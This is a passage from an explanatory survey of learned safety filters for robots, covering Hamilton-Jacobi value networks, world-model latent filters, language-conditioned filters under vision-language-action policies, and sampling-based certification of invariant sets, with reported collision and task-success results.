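A set learned for one scene is little use to a robot that enters a new building. Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024), in *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, trained a network that also takes a laser scan of the surroundings as input. The network predicts the Hamilton-Jacobi value for the obstacles in the scan, so the robot doesn't have to solve the equation again.

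The robot was a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot with far too many state variables to solve the equation on a grid. The researchers instead used a model whose only states are position and heading and whose inputs are forward speed and turning rate. The filter treats every difference between this model and the real robot, such as slipping feet, as an adversarial disturbance. The researchers solved the equation for 1,000 random scenes with different obstacles and disturbance bounds, which took about 35 minutes, and then trained the network for about 8 hours. While walking, the robot estimates the current disturbance bound by comparing its recent motion with the model's predictions.

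To guard against dangerous overestimates, researchers compared the network with the true solution at 10 million validation points. The network overestimated the value by more than 0.49 metres at no more than 1% of the points, so the filter intervenes when the predicted value falls to 0.49 metres. Reducing that share to 0.1% would have required a threshold of 0.99 metres.

The table shows the number of collisions in 100 simulated trials for three controllers, with the full filter and with parts of it removed.

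| Controller | No filter | No disturbance estimate | No calibration | Full filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agile policy | 25 | 35 | 19 | 9 |
| Planner that avoids obstacles | 28 | 22 | 9 | 0 |
| Planner that ignores obstacles | 80 | 79 | 55 | 8 |

Both protections mattered. For the planner that ignores obstacles, the filter was almost useless without the disturbance estimate. The agile policy's collision rate fell, but so did its speed in successful runs, from 2.1 to 1.2 m/s.

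On the real robot, Lin and colleagues tested five controllers ten times each in an obstacle course. Collisions fell from 31 in 50 runs without the filter to one with it, and from 48 to 9 after they placed an oil-soaked tarpaulin in front of the first obstacle. Some of the remaining collisions may reflect the delay before the robot detects that the floor has become slippery. The filter was too restrictive in very cluttered places, so they switched off the calibration there and ignored laser readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot. The 1% figure doesn't apply in that mode.

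### Learning safety from camera images

Spilling a drink or knocking over a vase is hard to describe using positions and speeds, so some recent filters learn from camera images. They use a world model, a network that compresses each image into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how that state changes with the robot's actions. A second network learns the safety value by reinforcement learning on the world model's predictions, so any mistakes in those predictions carry over to the value.

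One precaution is to treat uncertain predictions as unsafe. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* measures uncertainty by how much an ensemble of models disagrees. Its safety filter keeps the robot away from failures and from states where the models disagree. As the robot collects data, the models agree on more states and the filter becomes less restrictive. In two simulated tasks, a cart balancing a pole and a two-legged walker, this reduced failures during training by at least two orders of magnitude compared with established methods. The method takes numerical states as input, not images.

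The models in an ensemble can also make similar predictions that are all wrong. In a simulation from *When World Models Lie*, a car drove onto a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. One existing filter measured disagreement within an ensemble, and another measured inconsistency between successive safety estimates. Both measures stayed low as the car drove into an obstacle, because neither compared the predictions with what happened.

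Cao and Bansal measure the model's error as the distance between the latent state it predicted and the one inferred from the next camera image. Recent errors determine the radius of a ball around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest safety value it can find in that ball. In the simulation, the error rose sharply on the slippery patch, and the filter steered the car away in time.

They also ran 480 hardware tests with an arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Each test replayed a recorded sequence of actions and let the filter intervene. Half of the sequences had originally failed. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, their filter rescued twice as many of the failing sequences as the best competing filter. The replayed actions didn't react to the filter, so these tests provide little evidence about whether a policy could finish its task after an intervention.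 In a separate simulation where the policy did react, the filter that treats disagreement as unsafe had the fewest failures when the model was wrong, but it often made the arm stall.

### Filters beneath vision-language-action models

Vision-language-action models can carry out many tasks from written instructions, and their safety rules may change as often as their tasks. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained a single filter that takes the rule as text, such as "avoid the milk box". Its input comes from the image and language layers of π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model. It filtered actions from simpler controllers that ignored the rule.

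*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) reports tests of a safety filter beneath a vision-language-action policy. The table compares simulation results for the two.

| Test | Collisions, no filter | Collisions, filter | Task success, no filter | Task success, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-Link Safety Filtering*, moving hazards | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
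| Tabbara and colleagues, grasping | 76% | 46% | 100% | 40% |
| Tabbara and colleagues, wiping | 84% | 72% | 62% | 6.4% |

The rows come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the filters. They show that both filters reduce collisions but leave many, and that the language-based one also keeps the robot from doing much of its work. Collision and success rates can each mislead on their own. For example, a robot that never moves has no collisions. Park and colleagues therefore use the share of episodes that are both completed and free of collisions as their main measure. The multi-link filter raised the policy's score on this measure from 29.4% to 50.4%.

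Vision errors cause only some of the language-based filter's failures. When Tabbara and colleagues gave a version of the filter the exact positions of all objects, the robot completed more of the grasping episodes than it did with vision, but it still collided in 46% of them. Errors in the learned safety value and the corrective actions must therefore also contribute.

The filter responded to the text. When the controller moved the arm toward each of two familiar objects in turn, the arm touched the named obstacle in 26% of grasping runs and the other object in 74%. With objects the filter had not seen in training, the figures were 52% and 60%, so it barely distinguished the obstacle from the other object.

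Training such a filter also requires labelled failures. Tabbara and colleagues tested eleven vision-language models on 500 images, half of which showed a broken rule. The best, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56% of the failures, and two models detected none. A filter trained on such labels would learn to make dangerous errors, so the team calculated the labels from exact distances in the simulator.

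### What sampling can certify

When no one can prove that a learned set is invariant, a designer can still test it on random states. In *Finite-Step Invariant Sets for Hybrid Systems with Probabilistic Guarantees*, Dietrich, Madabushi and colleagues (2026) do this for systems such as walking robots, whose state they examine once per step. Their program samples states from a candidate set, simulates one step from each, and fits a smaller set around those that return to the candidate set. It repeats this until few enough states leave, then tests the final set on new samples. The test needs new samples because the program has already fitted the set to the old ones.

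If a fraction ε of the states in the set would leave it, the probability that N independent samples all stay is (1 - ε)^N. For N = 2,000 and ε = 1.03%, this is about one in a billion. If none of 2,000 samples leaves, the designer can therefore be almost certain that at most 1.03% of the states in the set would leave. When some samples leave, a similar calculation gives a larger bound.

More samples lower the bound but never bring it to zero, and invariance requires it to be zero. The bound also covers only a single step from a state chosen uniformly at random. After that step, the robot's state is no longer uniformly random, and its policy may steer it towards bad states. In the earlier example, (15, 4) was one of 505 states, but every cart that coasted at top speed from d = 47 reached it.

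A designer who cares about whole missions can sample missions instead. Some of the controllers that Lin and colleagues tested completed ten independent runs of the ordinary course without a collision, which rules out collision rates above 26% with 95% confidence. A thousand runs without a collision would rule out rates above 0.3%, and it would take about three million to rule out rates above one in a million. Yun and colleagues also reported 1,000 safe episodes per policy, but their guarantee comes from a theorem that covers every episode in the model.

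These bounds hold only if the robot's future situations resemble the test samples, and a safety filter can break this condition by causing recovery movements that are missing from the test data. The theorem in *When World Models Lie* limits how often the prediction error exceeds the radius of the ball, not how often the robot fails. With the settings used in the hardware tests, it guarantees with a probability of at least 75% that the error exceeds this radius in at most 45% of the time steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer. The experiments are much better evidence for that filter than the theorem is.

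Some methods check every state in a region instead of a sample. Lunardi and colleagues note that the time needed to verify a learned set exactly can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, avoid this by enclosing the network's output between simple linear bounds. Their program computes a region certain to contain every state the modelled robot can reach within a fixed time, and they applied it to systems with up to 72 dimensions. The region is larger than necessary, so a filter built on it could make restrictive errors, but it would not make dangerous ones within that time if the model is right. To guarantee safety after that, all the states in the region at the end of that time would have to lie inside a set already proved invariant.
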